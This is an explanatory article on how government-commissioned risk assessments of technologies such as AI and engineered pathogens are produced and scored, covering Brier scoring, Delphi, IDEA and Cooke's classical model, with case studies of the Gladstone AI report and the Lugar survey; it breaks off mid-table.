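# Methods behind government-commissioned assessments of emerging technology risk

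## What a government risk assessment is and how its findings can be scored

A government risk assessment is a study in which a public body, or someone working for it, sets out what harmful events might happen, how likely they are and how much damage they would do. Assessors can count past cases of floods or power cuts, but they usually have little data and no past disaster to count for new technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens, so they rely heavily on specialists' judgement. Governments still use the results. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* covers twenty member countries that use a national risk assessment, a periodic ranking of serious risks by likelihood and impact, to help decide how to manage those risks. Any such study can be scored on whether its probabilities match what later happens and whether its findings help anyone decide what to do.

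### Who commissions an assessment, and what it delivers

Legislatures, ministries and intelligence bodies commission assessments, but often have others write them. In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law, now part of *Title 6—Domestic Security* in the United States Code, that requires a report on global catastrophic risk within a year and another every ten years. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency are responsible for the reports. Each must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, and recommendations for legislation. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a federally funded research centre that the research organisation RAND runs for it. The resulting report, *Global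 Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examines six threats, including AI and severe pandemics.

Some governments turn to universities. Two Swiss federal bodies, one for civil protection and one for nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, commissioned a review of methods from ETH Zürich, which became Kohler's *Strategic Foresight* (2021). In the United States, the National Academies convene committees of outside experts, and one committee wrote *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020). Sometimes the government's own staff do the work. Canada has a secretariat of intelligence analysts who write forecasts for senior officials. In October 2023, a US presidential order required the agencies that oversee water, energy and other critical infrastructure to assess how AI might affect their sectors.

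A government risk assessment usually produces a ranking of risks (as in the UK National Security Risk Assessment), a set of probabilities, or a list of weaknesses with recommendations. Many reports mix these because the evidence is uneven. Willis and colleagues put the yearly chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 0.0067%, or about once in 15,000 years. For nuclear war this century, they could report only that published estimates range from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no number for an AI-enabled catastrophe. They called its likelihood "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. The law allowed this, since it calls for estimates of each specific threat only where they are feasible and credible.

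### The main methods

Expert elicitation is any procedure for getting judgements, often probabilities, from specialists where data are lacking. Its simplest forms are the interview and the survey. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds, so they can change their minds without embarrassment. Risk models split a disaster into steps, attach an estimate to each step and combine the estimates. Forecasting tournaments put precisely worded questions to many people and score the answers once the outcomes are known; people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments are called superforecasters. Prediction markets let participants trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability.

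Some methods rely on tests instead of estimates. A red team plays the adversary to find out whether an attack, plan or system works. AI researchers can also measure uplift, which is how much more successful people are at a task with access to an AI system than with only the tools they would otherwise have.

Planners also use scenarios. A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variants, and planners base emergency plans on it. Exploratory scenarios describe several possible futures without assigning them probabilities, and in a simulation exercise officials act out one of these futures. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later.

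### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an assessor is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. An assessor can do well on one and poorly on the other. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for probabilities, combines both.

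To compute it, code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, square it, and average over all forecasts. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and an assessor who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) notes that tournaments report twice the squared error, so scores from different studies may need halving before anyone compares them.)

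Squaring the error gives assessors a reason to be honest. Suppose an assessor believes the chance is p but states q. The score she expects is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen her expected score.

The average score also splits into parts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use the standard form:

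Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Calculating the three terms starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability, with all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in another, and so on. The share of all the forecast events that happened is b.

- Outcome variance is b(1 − b). It reflects how uncertain the questions were and is the same for every assessor who answers them.
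- Discrimination is the squared gap between the share of events that happened within a group and b, averaged over all forecasts. It is large when events happen often in some groups and seldom in others.
- Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged in the same way.

In an invented example, a ministry asks two assessors how likely each of ten ports is to suffer a serious cyberattack within a year. Four of them do. The cautious assessor knows that about 40% of ports suffer such attacks and gives every port a 40% chance. The informative assessor gives five ports a 90% chance and the other five a 10% chance. All four attacked ports are among those given 90%.

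| | Cautious assessor | Informative assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.24 − 0 + 0 = 0.24 | 0.24 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.09 |

The informative assessor's discrimination is 0.16 because the share of attacks was 80% in one of her groups and 0% in the other, each 40 points from the overall 40%. Her calibration is off by ten points in each group. The cautious assessor's calibration is perfect, but his forecasts are nearly worthless to a ministry that can protect only five ports, because they give it no reason to choose one port over another. Protecting the five ports she rated most at risk would have covered all four attacks. Good calibration alone is therefore a weak recommendation, since anyone who knows the base rate can achieve it by giving that rate as every forecast.

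Ten forecasts are also far too few to judge a forecaster by. If one more of her first five ports had been attacked, the share in that group would have risen from 80% to 100%.

### Why rare events resist scoring

That shortage of outcomes is much worse for catastrophes. In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Booker discusses the failure of nuclear deterrence. The historical record contains two uses of nuclear weapons, both in the same war, and a handful of close calls. She describes two scholars who draw opposite conclusions from this same record. Suppose one assessor estimates the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The probability of twenty years without a disaster is about 82% under the first estimate and 98% under the second, so such a period would hardly help to choose between them, even though they differ tenfold and might justify very different budgets.

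The Brier score can also mislead when the events being predicted are rare. Kohler imagines 20,000 mutations of a pandemic virus, four of which make it much more dangerous. One virologist declares every mutation harmless. Another flags twenty, including all four dangerous ones. If each "harmless" counts as 0% and each flag as 100%, the first virologist makes four errors and scores 0.0002, while the second makes sixteen and scores 0.0008, which is four times worse. Yet the second has cut the number of mutations to investigate by 99.9% without missing a dangerous one. For such cases Kohler suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of real dangers that were flagged. The first virologist gets 0 and the second 0.33, on a scale where 1 is best. However, the F1 score needs at least a few real dangers to count, and assessors of AI catastrophe or engineered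 pandemics may have none.

Vague wording further reduces the number of findings that can be scored. A phrase such as "possible but not probable" can't be scored until someone turns it into a number, and the event may be described too vaguely to check whether it happened. Mandel and Barnes found that about a fifth of the outcomes were too ambiguous to settle even in Canadian intelligence reports with numerical forecasts.

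Scoring can also require a long wait, as the first 30-year estimates under the US law will not fall due until the 2050s. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because it would arrive only once and has not yet done so.

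The last difficulty, which would remain even if assessors had unlimited time, is that a warning can prompt action that prevents the event and then look like a false alarm. For this reason, the National Academies committee considers the "hit rate" an inappropriate measure for horizon scanning. A forecast can also help make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that computing power per chip grows at a steady pace, which the chip industry adopted as a schedule and then worked to meet. An assessor could guard against these effects by forecasting what will happen if the government does nothing, but if the government does act, nobody can observe whether that forecast was right.

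### Substitutes for missing outcomes

Assessors have several ways to work around the lack of outcomes, but all of them test something other than the forecast that matters. One is to ask near-term proxy questions and trust the people who answer them well. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2022 tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity, some for the next few years and some for the year 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so assessors could not use the scores to tell whether the more worried or less worried forecasters deserved more trust. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that predicted no change, partly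 because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Proxy questions like these can reward people for habitually expecting nothing to happen, which is a dangerous habit when assessing catastrophes.

A second substitute is to have experts forecast the result of an experiment, such as a planned trial of whether an AI system helps novices with a laboratory task. The forecast can be checked in months, but it covers only one of the steps that lead to a disaster, not whether anyone will attempt the others.

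Simulated worlds allow more exact scoring because researchers can rerun them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city-building game at 30 points and replayed it from each point 1,000 times with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event such as a disaster occurred gave them its true probability, which can't be observed in the real world. They then asked 24 AI models to forecast events in the game. On the 940 questions about rare events, defined as those with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model overestimated, partly because the researchers selected these questions for their low true probabilities, and an unsure forecaster will tend to overestimate such events. The more capable models overestimated less. The method gives exact answers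 about rare events in a game, but it remains an open question how far the findings apply to human experts who estimate the risk of a pandemic.

Back-testing applies a method to a past period and compares its output with what happened. The comparison can mislead if knowledge of the outcome influences the output. Lee and colleagues warn that an AI model's training data may include the outcome. People who know the outcome may also misremember their own forecasts. Kohler recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts in 1988 to estimate the chance that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet collapse, they remembered their estimates as 31 percentage points higher, on average, than they had been. A back-test of human judgement is therefore of little use unless someone recorded the forecasts at the time.

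Consistency checks don't require outcome data. Booker describes an expert who gives an event a 5% chance of happening and later gives it a 90% chance of not happening, when the two should add up to 100%. Kohler describes a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to match humans at all tasks well before they matched humans at AI research, which is one of those tasks. Governments' assessments can also be checked against each other. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, from the Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich, compares how nine European countries rated five shared hazards, including pandemics and severe space weather. It reports noteworthy differences in the likelihood and impact ratings, even though the countries' exposure is correlated. These checks can expose errors, but an assessor who passes them all may still be wrong.

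Forecasters can also be scored against each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews one such scheme, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters more the closer they come to the answer of another group facing the same question. In a randomised test, people scored this way were significantly more accurate than people who simply gave their opinion, and about as accurate as people scored against the truth. But the scheme does not correct mistakes that both groups share.

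### What makes a finding actionable

An actionable finding is specific enough that a named body could choose, fund or change a measure because of it. Four features help make a finding actionable: a decision it bears on, an owner who can make that decision, a threshold at which the owner should act, and a measurable gap between how things are and how they should be. Few findings have all four. A finding with none of them may inform readers, but it gives nobody a reason to act differently.

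A probability alone is often not enough to guide a decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which compare the risk under different policies, and concrete triggers. In one of their examples, planners should revise any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research.

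Leaving out probability also causes problems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined 17 of the assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure, which agencies had prepared under a 90-day deadline. According to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, GAO checked them for six activities: documenting the method, identifying uses of AI, identifying risks, evaluating the level of risk, identifying countermeasures, and matching countermeasures to risks. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that none of the 17 measured both the harm an event would do and its probability. As a result, no agency had fully matched its countermeasures to its risks.

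GAO's own recommendation is a good example of an actionable finding. It identifies an owner (the Secretary of Homeland Security), a decision (to update the guidance and template that agencies use) and a gap (the missing activities), and GAO publicly tracks its status. The department agreed with the recommendation, but it was still open in February 2026, with completion expected in March 2027. Acting on a finding can therefore take years even when it has a clear owner.

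An assessment can score well on calibration and badly on actionability, or the reverse. Suppose one office reports a 5% chance that a cyberattack will cut off water to more than 100,000 people next year, and events it gives a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Its calibration is excellent, but the minister for water learns nothing about which pumps, passwords or suppliers to worry about. Suppose a second office puts the same chance at 60%, and its 60% forecasts come true one time in ten. But its testers also tried the control systems of 40 water companies and got into 31 of them with the factory password. The regulator can order the companies to change their passwords by a fixed date and repeat the test afterwards, which would be sensible whether the true chance of an attack was 60% or 5%.

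The bad number can still lead to bad decisions elsewhere. If the finance ministry uses it to divide money between water, hospitals and the power grid, water will get too much. The 5% figure becomes useful once somebody sets a threshold, such as a rule that the state keeps emergency water supplies for any region where the yearly risk exceeds 2%.

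## Interviews and surveys of experts

Assessors often start with interviews or surveys. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions and learn things that nobody has published. In a survey, everyone answers the same questions, so the answers are easier to count. Neither method usually includes the feedback rounds of a Delphi study. Three American assessments, one of AI and two of weapons of mass destruction, relied on interviews or questionnaires and are old enough for their warnings to be compared with events.

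### How an interview study is made

Assessors first choose whom to ask. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) define an expert as someone whose peers recognise their knowledge and experience. They advise assessors to recruit a friendly specialist early to help identify other experts, explain jargon and test the questions. They also recommend sampling from the whole field or, if it is small, approaching nearly everyone in it. In practice, many studies add participants by referral, with each interviewee suggesting a few more.

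An assessor can publish a list of participants without revealing who said what, or keep the names secret too. Anonymity lets employees criticise an employer without risking their jobs, but readers then can't judge how much a speaker was in a position to know, or whether three alarming quotations came from three people or one.

Most of the questions are open and move from the general to the specific. Booker and colleagues prefer face-to-face interviews, in which the interviewer can keep asking about assumptions and reasoning. This probing matters because experts who disagree are often answering slightly different questions. Booker and colleagues also suggest breaking a hard question into parts and then returning to the original, so the expert can revise the first answer. If the assessor wants a number, the expert should give a best estimate and then a low and a high one.

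Finally, the author reads the notes, groups the remarks into themes, picks quotations and draws conclusions. Two authors could write quite different reports from the same notes. Outsiders can check the synthesis only if the author publishes the questions and the number of people who held each view, and ideally the anonymised answers too.

### Where bias enters

Referral sampling can skew a study because people tend to recommend colleagues they trust, who often think as they do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study of AI safety researchers' opinions, acknowledges that everyone approached was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI could be an existential risk. Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody there was available to be interviewed, so the institute's views are largely missing.

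The choice of participants can determine the result of a survey or set of interviews. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people tried to find the sources of their disagreement about AI. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An assessor who drew nine in ten interviewees from the concerned group would report an average of about 18%, compared with about 2% if nine in ten were sceptics.

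Agreement can mislead as well. If 200 interviewees have read the same papers and talk to one another, the assessor may be counting one belief 200 times. Suppose the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of n people's estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With 200 interviewees and a mild correlation of 0.1, that is 9.6 people. Another 200 interviews would raise it only to 9.8.

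The choice of quotations can distort interview findings. An author with notes on 200 conversations may quote a dozen, and alarming remarks are more engaging to read. A quotation shows only that one person holds a view, but readers easily take it as typical. Booker and colleagues warn that an analyst can also distort results by grouping written answers in a way that supports a favoured conclusion.

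### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

Gladstone AI is a small company that briefs US officials on AI. In October 2022, after some of these briefings, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a study. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the study could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks that the bureau monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and published its report in March 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warn in *Defense in Depth* that people could turn advanced AI into a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it.

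The assessment draws on conversations held over thirteen months with more than 200 people from the US, UK and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and leading AI companies, as well as experts in security and computing. Its executive summary does not explain how these people were chosen, what they were asked or how many held each view.

*On the Gladstone Report*, a blog post by Zvi (2024), reproduces a Twitter thread by Edouard Harris, the report's lead author. Harris wrote that the team had concerns but no preconceptions, and that it looked for reasons to change its mind. Many researchers came forward on condition of anonymity. This probably skewed the sample, since worried employees have more reason to come forward than contented ones.

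Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* repeats the view of one person at a well-known lab that openly releasing a certain future model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". Readers cannot tell whether this person's colleagues agreed.

The executive summary contains no probabilities. The figures reported in the press came from a December 2023 poll, in which the team asked what Harris called "a handful" of researchers at leading labs about the chance of an AI disaster in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan reports that the authors warned these estimates were informal and likely to be heavily biased.

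It isn't clear what event the researchers were estimating. Egan describes it as an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects". In Harris's thread, it is the chance that the world would "end up on a path to" a catastrophic outcome during the year. *On the Gladstone Report* suggests a third possibility, an event that kills at least 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage. No AI incident in 2024 fitted the first or third description, but nobody can check whether the world got onto a "path". Even with a clear definition, a single year without the event would be weak evidence for or against any of the estimates, since such a year had a 96% chance under the lowest estimate and an 80% chance under the highest.

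Some people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe put little trust in their own numbers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The recommendations were far more specific than the probabilities. Harris and colleagues call for:

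- interim safeguards, including export controls on the advanced AI supply chain
- better preparation for AI incidents
- funding for safety research and standards
- a licensing agency and new rules on criminal and civil liability
- international agreements and an international AI agency

The recommendations assign the interim measures to the executive branch and the agency to Congress. According to TIME, the most drastic proposals would have Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and have the authorities urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), possibly with jail for offenders.

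The proposal also includes a way to set the limits, based on an "AI breakout timeline", which is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the current best. Emergency planners would work out how much warning they need, and the regulator would set limits that keep the timeline at least that long. In the worked example, the target is 18 months to match GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

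The Gladstone plan assigns owners and specifies decisions, two of the features that make a finding actionable, but its thresholds are only examples. Zvi criticised the computing limits as too aggressive, and a reply from the Gladstone side explained that the numbers were illustrations. Zvi answered that this warning had to appear everywhere a reader might see the numbers out of context.

Commentators often judged the report's evidence and its plan differently. Zvi mostly accepted its account of the danger but thought its case would not convince an informed sceptic. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the computer scientist David Bader saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats and a good plan. An early post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Safety Action Plan*, praised the proposals as detailed and concrete, although its author had read only the summary and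 skimmed the rest. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs.

Gladstone and Mark Beall, the report's third author, also had interests in the outcome. The report recommended heavy spending on educating officials about AI, which is Gladstone's business. Beall had left to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. These interests are a good reason to want the interview evidence in a form that others can check, though they don't make the findings wrong.

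Allen's prediction has held so far, as Congress has created no licensing agency and set no ceiling on training. Other measures overlap with the plan but are hard to attribute to it. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and studies of AI risk to finance and the power grid. These followed the executive order of October 2023, which predated the report and was revoked by President Trump in January 2025. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* describes how his administration's plan assigns a federal centre to help agencies and researchers share good practice in evaluating AI. The government also tightened export controls on AI chips after March 2024, but it had introduced them in October 2022, before it signed Gladstone's contract. The State Department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided about the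 bureau's list of monitored risks.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, began a poll on nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) explains that he sent it to 132 experts whose opinions he valued, including people from the left and the right and several dozen from abroad. Eighty-five replied. He published their names but not their individual answers, and cautioned that the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll" of the whole field.

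Eight questions asked for the probability of an attack somewhere in the world within five or ten years. The ten-year answers were:

| Attack | Median | Mean | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | 0.085 |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 20% | 32.6% | 0.106 |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 30.5% | 0.093 |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 40% | 39.8% | 0.158 |

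Booker and colleagues conclude that none of these attacks occurred, so the mean forecasts have a Brier score of 0.11, the average of the last column. That is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but worse than the 0.0025 for answering 5%. Individual respondents did worse, on average, than the group mean, because squaring the errors gives extreme answers more weight. Four respondents gave a nuclear attack a 100% chance, and each scores 1 on that question.

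The fact that none of the four attacks happened is still weak evidence. If the attacks were independent, the group's figures gave a chance of 0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602, or about 20%, that none would happen. The forecaster who gave each attack a 5% chance implied 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The outcome favours her forecasts by about four to one, which would not be enough to convince anyone who already had good reasons to trust the experts. The ratio is smaller if the risks are linked. In the extreme case where the other attacks would happen only if a dirty bomb attack did, it falls to about 1.6 to one (95% against 60%).

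One disputed case could reverse the ranking. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine. The explosives caused most of the deaths, so not counting the bombings as major chemical attacks is reasonable. If they did count, the group's Brier score would be 0.21 and the 5% forecaster's would be 0.23.

The survey's questions about new nuclear powers are a clearer test. On average, respondents expected 1.8 new nuclear-armed countries within five years, 4.0 within ten and 7.5 within twenty. Only North Korea carried out a first nuclear test in that time, in 2006. Of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question, only eight expected fewer than two. Nearly everyone overestimated, so asking more people like them would not have corrected the error.

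Michael Krepon, one of the 85, looked back in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) and asked why proliferation experts were so pessimistic. He was persuaded by Richard Betts's explanation that the people interested in the question are the ones inclined to worry about it.

Booker and colleagues' reanalysis for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also found that about 12% of answers across the eight attack questions fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Many respondents probably wrote exactly 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know, and such answers raise the average estimate for a rare event.

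Lugar also treated small differences as findings. He called a biological attack slightly more likely than a nuclear one over five years because the average estimates were 19.7% and 16.4%. Booker and colleagues found this difference, and several others, statistically insignificant. Their test exaggerated the uncertainty by treating an average of percentages as a share of yes-or-no answers, but they were probably right about this comparison, since the median was 10% for both attacks.

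Lugar claimed that the combined risk of some attack might be as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He had not asked the experts to estimate the combined risk, and he did not explain how he arrived at the figures. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them. (Combining the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, but Lugar warned against such a calculation.) CBS News nevertheless reported the combined risk as the experts' own conclusion. It also reported that none of them thought their country was spending enough on non-proliferation, although about a fifth had said spending was about right.

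Lugar's own interests may have shaped the synthesis. He and another senator, Sam Nunn, had founded a programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and Nunn was one of the 85 respondents. Lugar reported that more than a quarter of the respondents named the programme or one of its aims as the top priority. Booker and colleagues object that he pooled several of the programme's aims into one category but counted rival goals separately.

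Later authors mostly ignored Lugar's caution. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and classed 105 as uncritical, including 15 that raised doubts but used the numbers anyway. Only 14 of the documents mentioned how widely the answers varied. An appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) includes a 2005 paper in which Pinker gave 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world. Citations could also be circular, as when respondents recommended a study by the nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn, who later cited the survey as a source of well-informed opinion.

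Despite this attention, Booker and colleagues found little direct evidence that the survey changed minds or policy. They found no official policy document from Congress or the executive branch that cited it.

### The Graham–Talent commission

In 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent made a bolder forecast. Its members and staff interviewed more than 250 officials and experts. The commissioners wrote in their report, *World at Risk*, that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and urgently. They thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The commission's view was not fully independent of Lugar's survey, because Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar known for his warnings about nuclear terrorism, had answered the survey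 before serving on the commission.

By the deadline, terrorists had carried out no nuclear attack and no biological attack with mass casualties. The forecast's date made it easier to check than most warnings, but its wording left room for argument about attacks much less deadly than those the commissioners clearly had in mind. In April 2013, someone mailed letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator. That same month, prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, a term that US criminal law applies to ordinary bombs.

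On that reading, "more likely than not" gets a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than a forecast of 50% would get. If the commissioners meant 51%, the outcome was only about twice as likely under a 5% forecast as under theirs. They could also reply that governments heeded the warning and prevented an attack, but in January 2010 they gave the US government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack, which counts against this defence. The grade was more useful to officials than the forecast because it identified a specific capability to improve.

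### What interviews find

Interviews and open questions are better for uncovering problems than for estimating their probability, because respondents can raise dangers that the assessor has not thought of and so could not have put in a forecasting question. When Lugar asked which risks were underrated, respondents mentioned attacks on the food supply, former weapons scientists who might sell their knowledge, and the theft of pathogens from laboratories in former Soviet republics. Officials could follow up each of these by inspecting a site or funding a programme. Lugar's team considered the written answers more informative than the percentages but gave the percentages prominence because they would attract the press. The survey's section on policy and priorities contained 30% of the questions but drew less than a tenth of the later references to individual questions.

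Insiders may also say things in interviews that they will not say in public. Harris heard of a running joke at one lab that, because its security was so poor, it was doing more than America's adversaries to advance their AI. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, his brother and co-author Jeremie said researchers had described heavy pressure on labs to work faster.

Later events gave these concerns some support. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their worries. A month later, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. A joke told to an interviewer can help a government decide which lab to inspect first, even though it can't establish how secure that lab is.

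## Structured elicitation: Delphi, IDEA and weighted panels

Assessors who ask experts for probabilities can't easily tell whether the experts understood the question in the same way, whether a famous colleague swayed them, or which of them to trust most. Structured elicitation addresses these problems by fixing in advance how assessors ask a question, share the answers and combine them. The best-known protocols are Delphi, which keeps answers anonymous; IDEA, which adds a discussion; and Cooke's classical model, which tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well.

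### Delphi

RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s while working for the US Air Force. In an early experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was only about twice the lowest. Nobody knows whether the later estimates were more accurate, because no such attack ever took place.

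Modern studies follow much the same steps. The experts read a briefing before the first round. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone an unsigned summary that includes the arguments for unusually high and low answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the planned rounds are complete. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts the usual length of a three-round study at three to four months. Bigger projects take far longer. Several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a risk model used in an assessment of five US nuclear plants.

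Even when answers are anonymous, people can still move towards the majority view simply because most others hold it. Convergence may therefore reflect either better information or conformity. Readers can judge which is more likely if the facilitator publishes the answers from every round and the reasons people gave for changing their minds.

### IDEA

IDEA, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the experts talk to each other. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ, what the question means and what evidence some of them have missed. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator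 combines these, usually by averaging.

If the question is about a quantity, such as the number of days a cyberattack would close a port, each estimate has four parts:

1. the lowest value the expert thinks realistic
2. the highest
3. a best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

The best guess comes third because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. The fourth part counters overconfidence. Booker warns that a range experts are 90% sure of can be two or even three times too narrow. In IDEA, experts choose the range first and then rate their confidence in it, and the facilitator rescales all the ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40 days, with a range of 30 to 60 days and a confidence of 60%. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best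 guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 25 to 70 days.

In three studies published in 2010, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues put four-part questions about disease rates and marine wildlife to 79 experts. After rescaling to 80% confidence, the experts' ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in earlier studies of experts. A Melbourne team later tested the whole IDEA protocol by randomly assigning 76 people to eight groups, asking them to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and comparing the estimates with the outcomes. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual estimates, and the second estimates were better than the first. However, everyone used IDEA, so the test can't show whether it works better than Delphi, or whether the discussion helped more than thinking again would have.

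### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology. Experts first answer seed questions from the same field as the target question. The assessor knows the answers to these or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example in which experts estimate what share of European children went unvaccinated in 2015–2018. They do this in November 2019, a month before the World Health Organization publishes the figures. The target question is about the share in 2030.

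For every question, the experts give a low value, a median and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The three values create four bins, and a well-calibrated expert should find about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. It starts with a measure of how far the expert's results are from those shares:

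T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. (It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

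The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. For each seed question, the assessor takes the span of values that covers the experts' answers and the true answer, and widens it by 10% at each end. The assessor then sums p ln(p/r) over the expert's bins, where p is the probability assigned to a bin and r is the share of the span that the bin takes up. The information score is the average of these sums over all the seed questions. Experts who spread their probability evenly across the span score 0.

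Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The pooled answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

In an invented example, a ministry has enough supplies to last 20 days if a cyberattack closes its main port. It tests three experts on ten seed questions, then asks them how long the closure would last.

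| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
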